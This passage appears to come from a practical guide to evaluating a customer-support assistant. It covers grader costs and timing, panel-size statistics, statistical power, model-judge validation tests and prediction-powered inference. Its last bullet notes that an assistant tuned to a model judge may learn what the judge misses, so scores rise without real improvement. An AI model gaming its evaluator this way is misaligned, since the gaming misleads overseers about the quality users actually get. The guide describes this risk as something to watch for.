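Companies can hire non-experts cheaply through Prolific, a site that recruits people for online studies. According to Prolific's *What is your pricing?*, participants must be paid at least $8 an hour, and Prolific recommends at least $12. Companies also pay a fee of about 43% of the participants' earnings, so an hour at $12 costs $17.14. At the same rate, the fee would add $643 to the cheaper budget above.

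Graders with relevant knowledge cost more. For *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), researchers paid $35 an hour to 46 graders, each with a degree in the subject of the documents they judged. Fortune reported in January 2026 that the hiring company Mercor claims to pay its contractors an average of $86 an hour. At the top of the market, recruiters advertised $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

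Advertised rates for similar work also vary widely. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists rates from $24 to $300 an hour across platforms for work in law, medicine and finance open to US residents in early December 2026. These figures come from a commercial job board's count of advertisements, so they don't show what people earned.

Cost also depends on location. In China, *LexPilot* (2026), a test of legal chatbots, paid reviewers with master's degrees in law $15 an hour and undergraduates $7. A company that needs graders to check facts may be able to hire qualified people wherever wages are lowest. To grade condescension, it needs people who know how a phrase sounds to its customers, which limits where it can hire.

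Some projects pay graders per item instead. In *RAVEL* (2026), writing experts received $10 for scoring a set of nine texts, or $1.11 per text. A fixed price makes the budget predictable, but it rewards graders for hurrying. The project in *When Reviews Disagree* (2026) paid graders by time because the scientific reviews they read varied so much in length and difficulty.

A company that pays graders per item should first find out how long the work takes. Before the human evaluation in *A Universal Avoidance Method for Diverse Multi-branch Generation* (2026), the researchers did the task themselves for six hours, then set the pay at $0.50 per example so that graders would earn at least the minimum wage. But people who designed a task are probably faster at it than newcomers, so the support company should time its new graders during the pilot.

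### How long a grading takes

The four minutes in the budget are an assumption, and published grading times range from seconds to more than an hour. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), three students checked model answers against known correct ones, each making 3,600 judgements in about six hours, or about one every six seconds. Graders in *F-Actor* (2026) took just under a minute to rate a dialogue for coherence and faithfulness to a given story.

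Grading professional work takes longer. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 lawyers to judge legal documents that a model had written at three intended levels of quality. The lawyers took a median of 4.73 minutes to score one document with a detailed rubric and 1.92 minutes to choose between two. Experts in *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI on professional tasks, took over an hour per comparison because they had to examine reference files and explain their choices in detail. At that speed, having three experts each judge 300 comparisons at $150 an hour would cost more than $135,000.

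The lawyers were faster when comparing documents than when using the rubric, and they picked out the document meant to be better more often (67% of the time, against 54% with the rubric). But the better documents were usually longer. In a follow-up with the lengths reversed, Yang, Chen and colleagues estimated that about two thirds of the comparisons' advantage over guessing was associated with length. Some lawyers may have saved time by choosing the longer document. The time for a single judgement is also a poor guide to the cost of a whole evaluation, since comparison was the slowest method in the Fraunhofer study, where people judged every possible pair.

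### More replies or more graders

With a fixed budget, the company can have a few people grade many replies or many people grade a few. The better choice depends on where the uncertainty in the average score comes from. If the same $k$ graders score all $n$ replies, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{V_{\text{output}}}{n} + \frac{V_{\text{grader}}}{k} + \frac{V_{\text{residual}}}{nk}.$$

$V_{\text{output}}$ measures how much replies vary in quality, and $V_{\text{grader}}$ measures how much graders vary in severity. $V_{\text{residual}}$ covers all other variation, such as from a lapse of attention or one grader's dislike of a particular phrase. The square root of the total is the standard error, the typical distance between the panel's average and the average the company would get from all possible replies and graders.

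Suppose the company is scoring completeness from 1 to 5, and the three variances are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. With 300 replies and three graders, the variance is

$$\frac{0.5}{300} + \frac{0.1}{3} + \frac{0.4}{900} \approx 0.035,$$

so the standard error is about 0.19. Nearly all of this comes from the graders. If the three people happen to be harsh, reading another thousand replies won't make them less so. With 100 replies and ten graders, the standard error falls to about 0.12, for 1,000 gradings instead of 900.

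If the total number of gradings is fixed at $N$, the variance is lowest when

$$k = \sqrt{N \times \frac{V_{\text{grader}}}{V_{\text{output}}}}.$$

For 900 gradings, that gives about 13 graders and 67 replies. Training lowers the best number of graders, because each new grader needs three hours of it before scoring anything. But even if the ten-grader panel had to offset its extra training by scoring fewer replies, it could still score 58 and reach a standard error of about 0.14.

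The formula applies when the replies and graders are random samples, the graders' residual errors are independent, and the company wants to know what people like these graders would think in general. If the head of support sets the standard, her severity is part of what the company is measuring, and the $V_{\text{grader}}$ term disappears. The calculation is for an average across many replies. A company that needs a reliable score for each reply will need more graders per reply, as the Spearman-Brown formula shows.

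### When the same graders score both versions

The support company mainly wants to know the difference between two versions. If every grader scores both, and is equally severe with each, severity cancels out. With $n$ replies from each version, the variance of the difference is

$$\frac{2V_{\text{output}}}{n} + \frac{2V_{\text{residual}}}{nk}.$$

For a fixed number of gradings, the second term stays the same however the company divides them, and the first shrinks as $n$ grows. By this formula, it is now better to add replies than graders, and best to use only one grader. That conclusion depends entirely on the assumption of equal severity. A customer with limited English may be no harsher than other graders on the old version but much harsher on the new one, because its front-door analogies insult her. Averaging over more replies doesn't remove such differences, which add a term $V_{\text{reaction}}/k$,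 where $V_{\text{reaction}}$ is the variation between graders in how much better or worse they find the new version.

The table gives standard errors for 900 gradings in total, first for one version's average and then for the difference between the two versions. For the difference, half the replies come from each version. The last column assumes a $V_{\text{reaction}}$ of 0.05.

| Graders | Replies in total | One version's average | Difference, equal severity | Difference, with varied reactions |
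|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 300 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 150 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 90 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

A single grader is the best choice when graders are equally severe, but the worst when reactions vary. Three to six graders do reasonably well in both cases, so that range suits a company that doesn't know how much its customers differ.

The comparison is even more precise if both versions answer the same customer messages. Some messages are harder to answer completely than others, and the part of $V_{\text{output}}$ that comes from this difference then also cancels.

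Several researchers have chosen more items over more graders. The organisers of a 2024 competition in answering questions from documents chose to check only the first citation in each sentence on many topics, rather than many citations on a few topics, according to *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025). In *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), a study of explanations for parts of neural networks, one or two raters per item gave the lowest expected error for most budgets. But Pandita and colleagues found that tracking how each rater behaves across items raised the budget needed for a significant result. On a dataset about toxic language, it also raised the best number of raters from 9 to 20. People disagree about toxicity and condescension for much the same reasons, so the toxicity result is probably the closer guide for the support company.

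The statistic a company uses to compare systems can also affect whether it is better to grade more items or to collect more ratings of each item. In the simulations in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, more items worked better when the statistic counted how often one model beat another, and more ratings of each item worked better when it measured the average size of the models' errors.

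### What a small evaluation can miss

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects a real difference. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. Detecting a small difference takes a large sample, as this calculation for pairwise comparisons shows. The calculation assumes that each judgement is independent and that the company tests for a difference from 50% at the usual 5% significance level.

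| True share of pairs in which graders find the new version more condescending | Pairs needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | 783 |

Halving the preference rate's distance from 50% roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed to detect the preference. The 100 pairs that the support company used earlier were plenty for a 70% result, but a test of that size would miss a true 60% preference about half the time.

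In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) surveyed human evaluations of language systems from a 2019 conference. Of those using rating scales, 69% tested 100 or fewer items and 57% collected three ratings of each. The researchers then used several large datasets to estimate how much items and graders vary, and simulated thousands of ratings. With the variation found in most of the datasets, three graders and 100 items gave too little power to reliably detect differences between systems smaller than about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is 0.8 points on a five-point scale, which many developers would notice without a study.

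Those simulations included graders who reacted differently to the two systems. With the high-variation figures, these reactions account for about 86% of the variance in the difference between the systems' scores when three graders grade 100 items. Grading 1,000 items would reduce the standard error only from 0.068 to 0.064, while using ten graders would reduce it to 0.039. Card and colleagues therefore especially recommend more graders per item.

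Practice has changed little since then. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people judged longer texts. Among papers that reported the numbers, the median was 170 outputs and three graders. None of the 284 used a power analysis to choose its sample size, and only 9% reported statistical measures such as confidence intervals. Larger samples aren't always enough. For summarising systems that differed only slightly on a word-overlap score, *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) estimated a power of about 20% with 100 texts and about 50% with 500.

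A small study can also produce an exaggerated difference. Suppose the new version's replies are really 0.1 points less complete, and the standard error of the difference is 0.16. The result will be statistically significant only if the measured difference is at least 0.31 points, so any significant difference will be at least three times the real size, and it may be in the wrong direction. If the result is not significant, the company hasn't shown that the versions are equally good. It should report the confidence interval, which would show that differences of a few tenths of a point in either direction remain possible.

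A small sample can easily miss rare faults. If the new version insults 1 customer in 100, a sample of 100 replies has a 37% chance of containing no insults, and a sample of 300 has a 5% chance. Extra graders can't catch a fault in a reply that isn't in the sample, so a company worried about rare but serious faults should spend its money on grading more replies, even if only one person reads each.

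The company can estimate the variances for its own study from a pilot. A pilot with thirty replies and three graders will give only a rough idea of how much graders differ, so the company should repeat the calculation with lower and higher values. If even the lower values require more gradings than it can afford, it may be better to skip the study or look only for large differences.

### Delay, old results and strain on graders

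Sixty hours shared among three graders is 20 hours each. With two 50-minute sittings a day, the scoring takes 12 working days, plus the time to write the rubric and train the graders. If the new version fixes a mistake about refunds, customers will keep getting the wrong answer until the company releases it. Ten graders scoring 90 replies would need six hours each and could finish in four days.

Longer working days are a risky way to save time. *When Reviews Disagree* limited its graders to six hours a day because each pair of reviews took 30 to 40 minutes of careful reading. *LLMEval-Fair* (2025) spread each expert's work on preparing test questions over 30 to 60 days to reduce mistakes caused by fatigue.

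A model may change before people finish grading its outputs. Shah and colleagues tested seven versions of their note-writing system, using a model to apply the clinicians' rubrics. The median score stayed at 83% to 84% for four versions, then rose to about 95% when the developers updated the underlying models. A careful human study of the fourth version would have been out of date after that update. The notes also became harder to tell apart, and the agreement between rankings from different clinicians' rubrics fell from a $\tau$ of 0.47–0.57 to 0.38–0.43. A sample large enough for the early versions might therefore be too small for later ones.

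The support company can reuse its rubric, customer messages and control replies, but it has to pay for new scores whenever the assistant changes substantially. It makes sense to run the full study only for releases that could noticeably change the tone, and to have people read a smaller sample after minor updates.

Grading can also distress the graders. Of the papers that Mei and colleagues reviewed, 26 concerned safety or attempts to make a model break its rules, work that can involve reading hateful or violent text. Only 11% of all the papers said whether an ethics board had considered the study. Ordinary support work can also be distressing, because some messages come from abusive or desperate customers. Limits on working hours may keep scores accurate without protecting graders, who can grade a disturbing message correctly and still be upset by it afterwards.

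The company should warn graders about such material before they accept the job, spread it across sittings, and let them skip a reply without losing pay. It should also budget for breaks and for someone the graders can talk to. The company should record skipped replies, because they may include the assistant's worst failures, and leaving them out would make its average score look better than it is. A second grader who has agreed to read difficult material can score them.

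## Dividing the grading between people and model judges

Most of the human budget pays for scoring that a model judge can do for very little money. A model would score 300 texts in about a minute for $1.20, at the speed and price RAND measured in 2025, while the support company's three graders need 60 hours. The company can use the model's scores only if they are good enough.

### Model judges and non-experts

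*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues at RAND, 2026) tested model judges on four sets of texts that experts had already scored: 235 persuasive essays by school students, 48 answers to biology questions, 70 records of AI agents ordering DNA from a supplier, and 596 responses to harmful requests. The researchers measured error as the average distance from the experts' score, where 0.1 is a tenth of the scale.

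They also ran a small pilot with human graders on two of the sets. Three administrative assistants each graded 47 different essays, and three research assistants with little training in biology each graded all 48 biology answers.

| | GPT-4.1 | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Error on essays | 0.134 | 0.159 |
| Error on biology answers | 0.120 | 0.187 |
| Cost and time for 47 essays | $0.19, 10 seconds | $300, 5 hours |
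| Cost and time for 48 biology answers | $0.16, 16 seconds | $240, 4 hours |

The non-experts cost $60 an hour. At the pay Prolific recommends, they would still have cost about 400 times as much as the model.

The difference in accuracy is much less certain than the difference in cost. On the biology answers, it shrank to 0.015 and was no longer statistically significant once Dev and colleagues allowed for differences between individual graders. On the essays, a significant difference of 0.030 remained, but the pilot could reliably detect only differences of about 0.035 or more, so the measured gap may be exaggerated. It's also unclear how independent the human grades were, because the main text says the instructions discouraged outside resources, while the appendix says graders were neither encouraged to use AI tools nor discouraged from using them.

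Even if a model clearly outperformed these graders, that would not show that it could replace experienced ones. The experts who originally scored the essays typically had about ten years of practice, and the study doesn't report how far one expert's scores were from the others'. The essays also came with an established rubric about evidence, organisation, vocabulary and grammar, which are very different from a quality like condescension. But all five models in the study date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better.

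The study's advice on setting up a model judge is more widely useful. Giving the model the experts' own rubric in a single prompt generally worked best. Having a model rewrite the rubric in more detail raised GPT-4.1's error on the harmful requests from 0.098 to 0.436. Splitting the rubric into weighted parts usually hurt too, much as Huynh and colleagues found with yes-or-no questions. The support company should therefore start by giving the model judge the same rubric and anchor examples it gives its customers.

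### Comparing the model with a second person

A fair test of a model judge compares how often it agrees with people to how often two people agree with each other on the same items. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched 68% of people's choices between chatbot answers. That would make it nearly as good as a second person if two people agreed 70% of the time, but a poor substitute if they agreed 90% of the time.

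OpenAI's *GDPval* evaluated its automated grader this way. Experts could prefer a model's work, prefer a professional's work or call it a tie. The researchers calculated how closely the automated grader agreed with an expert and how closely two experts agreed. The second calculation needs work that at least two experts graded, so the two figures may not cover exactly the same items.

*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) compared human graders with a model judge on answers to business school cases. Three people with experience grading such cases each wrote a checklist and used it to score the answers before seeing the model's checklist or score. Two human scores were within ten percentage points of each other 46.7% of the time, compared with 40% for a human score and the model's score. On average, the model scored answers 6.4 points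 higher than the people did.

This apparent near-human agreement rests on only ten answers. With three graders, that gives 30 pairs of each kind, so the difference is 14 close pairs against 12. Agreement between the human graders was also low, partly because each had written a different checklist. One answer received human scores ranging from 0% to 100%. Graders who shared a rubric would probably agree more, which would make their level of agreement harder for a model to match.

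The comparison also has to be like for like. Suppose two customers' scores for respect have a correlation of 0.40, while the model's scores have a correlation of 0.50 with the average of six customers. The model seems to be ahead, but an average is easier to match than one person's scores. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of six has a reliability of 0.80, so another customer's scores should correlate with it at

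$$\sqrt{0.40 \times 0.80} \approx 0.57.$$

The model is actually slightly worse than one more customer would be.

### What good agreement can hide

In the earlier example with 100 ordinary replies, two graders agreed on 88, and each marked 14 as condescending. A model judge that marked every reply as fine would agree with each grader on 86, only two percentage points less than the graders agreed with each other, without ever detecting condescension. This failure would show up as a kappa of 0, but counting how many of the condescending replies the model catches is even more informative.

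*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports a real case of this. Gemini 3 Flash classified the length of chatbot replies correctly 81% of the time, but recognised only 14% of the replies that were too long. On naturalness, a quality closer to tone, its weighted kappa was a respectable 0.72. However, the conversations and reference labels were synthetic, so the kappa is weak evidence that the model judges tone as people do.

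Worse, people and the model can make the same mistake. If the model judge learns from graders who were taught by their trainer to reward every sympathetic opening, it will give gushing replies a 3 too, and comparing the panel's scores with the model's can't reveal the mistake.

A model judge may also be reliable enough to compare systems overall but not to grade individual answers. Patel and colleagues had three model judges grade the answers of three AI systems to 615 questions. All three judges ranked the systems in the same order overall, but they agreed on the order for only 35% of individual questions. The support company might similarly rely on a model's grades to tell which version of its assistant is more respectful on average, but not to decide whether to send a particular reply.

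### A test for replacing a grader

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the comparison with a second person into a yes-or-no decision. Their test needs at least three people and roughly 50 to 100 outputs. The support company could run it like this:

1. Three customers and the model judge score the same 100 replies without seeing one another's scores.
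2. The company sets aside one customer, Maria. For each reply, it checks whether her score or the model's is closer to the scores of the other two customers.
3. It calculates the share of replies on which the model does at least as well as Maria, and the share on which Maria does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
4. It subtracts an allowance, $\varepsilon$, from Maria's share because a person costs more than a model. Then it tests whether the model's share is significantly higher than the result.
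5. It does the same for the other two customers and corrects for having run several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people, which means two of these three.

Suppose the model is closer on 20 replies, Maria is closer on 22, and they tie on 58. The model's share is then 0.78 and Maria's is 0.80. The difference of 0.02 has a standard error of about 0.065, so the test statistic is

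$$t = \frac{0.02 - \varepsilon}{0.065}.$$

Calderon and colleagues used an allowance of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled graders and 0.1 for crowd workers. With 0.2, $t$ is about −2.8 and the model clearly beats Maria. With 0.1, $t$ is about −1.2, which is not significant. The result here depends on the allowance, so the company should choose the allowance before it sees the scores.

A pass means that the model is an acceptable replacement for a person like those on the panel. That is a low standard if the panel is careless, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report how well the people agreed. They also prove that when the scores are categories, a judge does best on this test by always giving the majority's answer. A model could therefore get a perfect result while ignoring the few customers who find a phrase insulting.

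*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* found that model judges' results varied a great deal between qualities, even within one task. When six models judged emotional support that models had written for queer teenagers, all six passed on sensitivity, but all six failed on four of the other nine criteria, often ones that needed more emotional intelligence or understanding of context. These judges, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, are now old models. Showing a model four scored examples improved nearly every judge tested, while asking it to reason step by step often made the results worse.

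### Newer models and qualities like tone

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence, from 18 models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.7, on 20 datasets. Its test suits panels in which different people score different items, as in many customer panels. The test repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human scores for each, replaces one of the three with the model's score, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The model passes if the researchers can be confident that disagreement, measured as $1-\alpha$, has not risen by more than 10%. For example, if the human alpha is 0.50, the mixed panel's alpha may fall to 0.45.

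The table gives results for the five GPT and Gemini models tested on text, with the study's default prompt.

| What people judged | Alpha for three people | Alpha with a model in place of one |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 0.90 | 0.38–0.61 |
| Abusive conversation | 0.72 | 0.68–0.73 |
| Moral judgement | 0.38 | 0.35–0.45 |
| Persuasiveness | 0.31 | 0.01–0.15 |
| Irony | 0.20 | 0.19–0.24 |
| Safety | 0.20 | 0.06–0.16 |

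No model passed the test for loneliness, even though people agreed almost perfectly about it. Using a model instead of a person made little difference for irony, which people barely agreed about. So a company can't predict how well a model will grade a quality from how vague it sounds or how much people agree about it. None of the 20 datasets measured condescension, so the support company still has to run its own test.

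Across all the datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%) with the default prompt. This rose to 95 (47%) when the researchers counted each model's best prompt. The second figure is probably too high, because trying several prompts on the same items gives a model several chances to pass by luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt.

Omar and colleagues advise using the test only if the human alpha is at least 0.2. In their simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, because replacing one near-random score with another changes little. About 100 items are often enough. To address the minority problem, they suggest running the test separately within each group, with at least three people from the group scoring each item. The support company has four customers with limited English, so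 it can do this if at least three of them score each reply in the test.

### Correcting many model scores with a few human ones

A model judge that makes mistakes can still be useful if the company measures those mistakes. Prediction-powered inference does this by combining a model's scores for many outputs with human scores for a few. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula for a yes-or-no judgement:

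$$\hat\theta = \hat p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j - Y_j).$$

$\hat p$ is the share of a large sample that the model flags. The sum covers a separate set of $m$ outputs that people have also judged, where $\hat Y_j$ is the model's verdict and $Y_j$ the human one, each 1 for yes and 0 for no. The formula subtracts the model's average error on those $m$ outputs from $\hat p$.

Suppose the model judge flags 280 of 2,000 replies from the new version as condescending, or 14%. A customer panel and the model both judge another 200 replies, picked at random:

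| | Customers say condescending | Customers say fine |
|---|---|---|
| Model says condescending | 18 | 6 |
| Model says fine | 14 | 162 |

The model flags 24 of these replies (12%) and the customers flag 32 (16%), so the model's rate is 4 percentage points too low. The corrected estimate is

$$14\% - (12\% - 16\%) = 18\%.$$

The customers' verdicts alone would have given 16%. The corrected figure is higher because the model flagged a larger share of the 2,000 replies than of the 200, which suggests that condescending replies were, by chance, slightly underrepresented in the smaller sample.

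The variance of the estimate has one part from each sample:

$$\frac{0.14 \times 0.86}{2{,}000} + \frac{0.10 - 0.04^2}{200} \approx 0.00055.$$

The 0.10 is the share of the 200 replies on which the model and the customers disagree. The standard error is about 2.3 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the customers' 200 verdicts alone. The 2,000 model scores have therefore added about as much precision as 40 more human verdicts. The gain depends mainly on how often the model is wrong:

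| Human-judged replies on which the model is wrong | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|
| 6 of 200 | 1.5 points |
| 20 of 200 | 2.3 points |
| 40 of 200 | 3.3 points |
| Customers' verdicts alone | 2.6 points |

If the model is a poor judge, this estimate is worse than one based on the human grades alone. PPI++, a refinement described in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), avoids most of this risk by adjusting the weight given to the model's scores. In the support company's example, giving them about 60% of their full weight would lower the standard error to 2.1 points.

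The method relies on the human-judged replies being representative. If customers judged only replies that had led to complaints, the company would be using the model judge's errors on those replies to correct its judgments of all the others. The company also needs a separate correction for each version of the assistant. The model judge may miss 1 percentage point of condescension in the old version but 7 points in the new one, perhaps because it doesn't count front-door analogies as condescending. Using the same correction for both would then make the new version look 6 points better, relative to the old one, than it is.

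The correction applies only to the average, so the company still doesn't know which of the 2,000 replies the model misjudged. It also treats the customers' verdicts as the truth, including any mistakes they share.

### Combinations that fail

Dietz (2026), in *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, argues that trying to save human time by showing graders the model's score and having them correct it where they disagree produces "expensive theater". People anchor on a number they have already seen, and those who are tired or in a hurry tend to just approve it. Dietz cites a 2024 experiment by Agudo and colleagues, in which people who saw a system's assessment before giving their own usually agreed with it even when it was wrong.

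The resulting scores can make the model seem like a much better judge than it is. Suppose it misjudges 20 of 100 replies, and a hurried reviewer corrects only five of them. The company will record 95% agreement between the model and a person, although the model was right only 80% of the time. If the company then gives the reviewed scores to the model as examples, 15 of them will teach it to repeat its own mistakes.

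Patel and colleagues avoided this by revealing the model's checklist and score only after people had written and applied their own. The graders then called 96% of the model's scores acceptable or mainly acceptable, although only 40% of the model's scores were within ten points of the human scores. People can accept a score they would probably not have given themselves, so approval is a much easier test to pass than independent agreement.

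Having people check only the replies that the model flags also fails. In the support company's sample of 200, customers would never see 14 of the 32 condescending replies, because the model had passed them. They would read only the 24 flagged replies and agree with 18 of the flags, which would look reasonably good. The company has to include some unflagged replies in every human check.

Dietz also objects to the usual alternative, in which people score a test set independently and developers adjust the model judge until it matches the human scores. Scoring independently prevents anchoring, but people get no help reducing a long output and a complicated rubric to one number. They also interpret the rubric differently, and their criteria drift as they read. These problems are serious for a ten-page research report but matter less for a four-sentence support reply graded on a three-point scale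 with anchor examples. The company also needs some independent human scores to tell whether its model judge works.

### People choose what matters, models look for it

Dietz proposes that experts decide which pieces of information a good answer to each request must contain, and that a model then search large numbers of outputs for them. The experts would use their judgement once per request instead of reading hundreds of similar answers. Researchers have evaluated texts with lists of this kind for over two decades, and Dietz and colleagues are working on tools that help people write them. These tools would match items already on the list to each answer, so that people spend less time rereading the same points.

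For the password customer, a support worker might list three things: whether the account is locked, when it will reopen, and what to do if it doesn't. A model can easily check any number of replies for these, and it would have found that the new version's reply left out the first. The worker should also say which items are essential. Otherwise the model will have to choose between replies that each contain a different item, which is the problem Pan and colleagues described.

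Writing a new list for every request would be expensive, as it was for the clinicians in Shah's study, but a support company can reuse most of its lists because it keeps getting the same few dozen questions.

The proposal suits content much better than tone. Condescension isn't a separate piece of information that a model could look for in a reply, and a list of warning signs could miss much of it, as written criteria sometimes did in the study by Spangher and colleagues. To grade respect, it makes more sense to have customers judge whole replies and use the model to extend their judgements.

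### The support company's division of labour

The company first runs the replacement test on 100 replies, overall and within the group of customers with limited English. If the model fails in either case, customers continue to score respect. If it passes in both, the company divides the work like this:

| Work | People | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reply answer the question? | Support workers list the necessary facts for each common request and check a random sample. | Looks for the facts in every reply. |
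| Does it treat the customer as a capable adult? | Customers score 200 random replies from each version without seeing the model's scores. | Scores those replies and another 2,000 from each version, with a separate correction for each. |
| Are any replies seriously insulting? | Customers read every reply that the model scores 1, mixed with some that it passed. | Finds candidates. |
| Is anything else wrong? | A few people talk to each new version with no rubric. | None. |

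If three customers each spend four minutes scoring each of the 400 replies for respect, the work takes 80 hours and costs $1,600 at $20 an hour. At RAND's price per text, the model's scores would cost less than $20. Nearly all the money goes to the human scoring, but the results cover more than 4,000 replies.

Between releases, customers score 50 random replies a month so that the company notices if the model judge stops matching them. A sample this small can reveal only a large change. If the model and the customers disagree on 10% of replies, the monthly estimate of the model's average error has a margin of about 9 percentage points either way. Pooling four months of scores reduces the margin to about 4 points.

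Some changes should send the company back to a full round of human grading without waiting for the monthly figures:

- The company changes the model behind the assistant or rewrites its instructions about tone.
- The provider updates the model that acts as the judge. The company's old corrections then describe a judge that it no longer uses.
- The rubric changes, or the assistant starts serving customers unlike those on the panel, for example in another country.
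- Complaints about tone rise while the model's scores stay the same.
- Developers train or adjust the assistant to get better scores from the model judge. The assistant may then learn whatever the judge fails to notice, and the scores will improve whether or not customers feel more respected.
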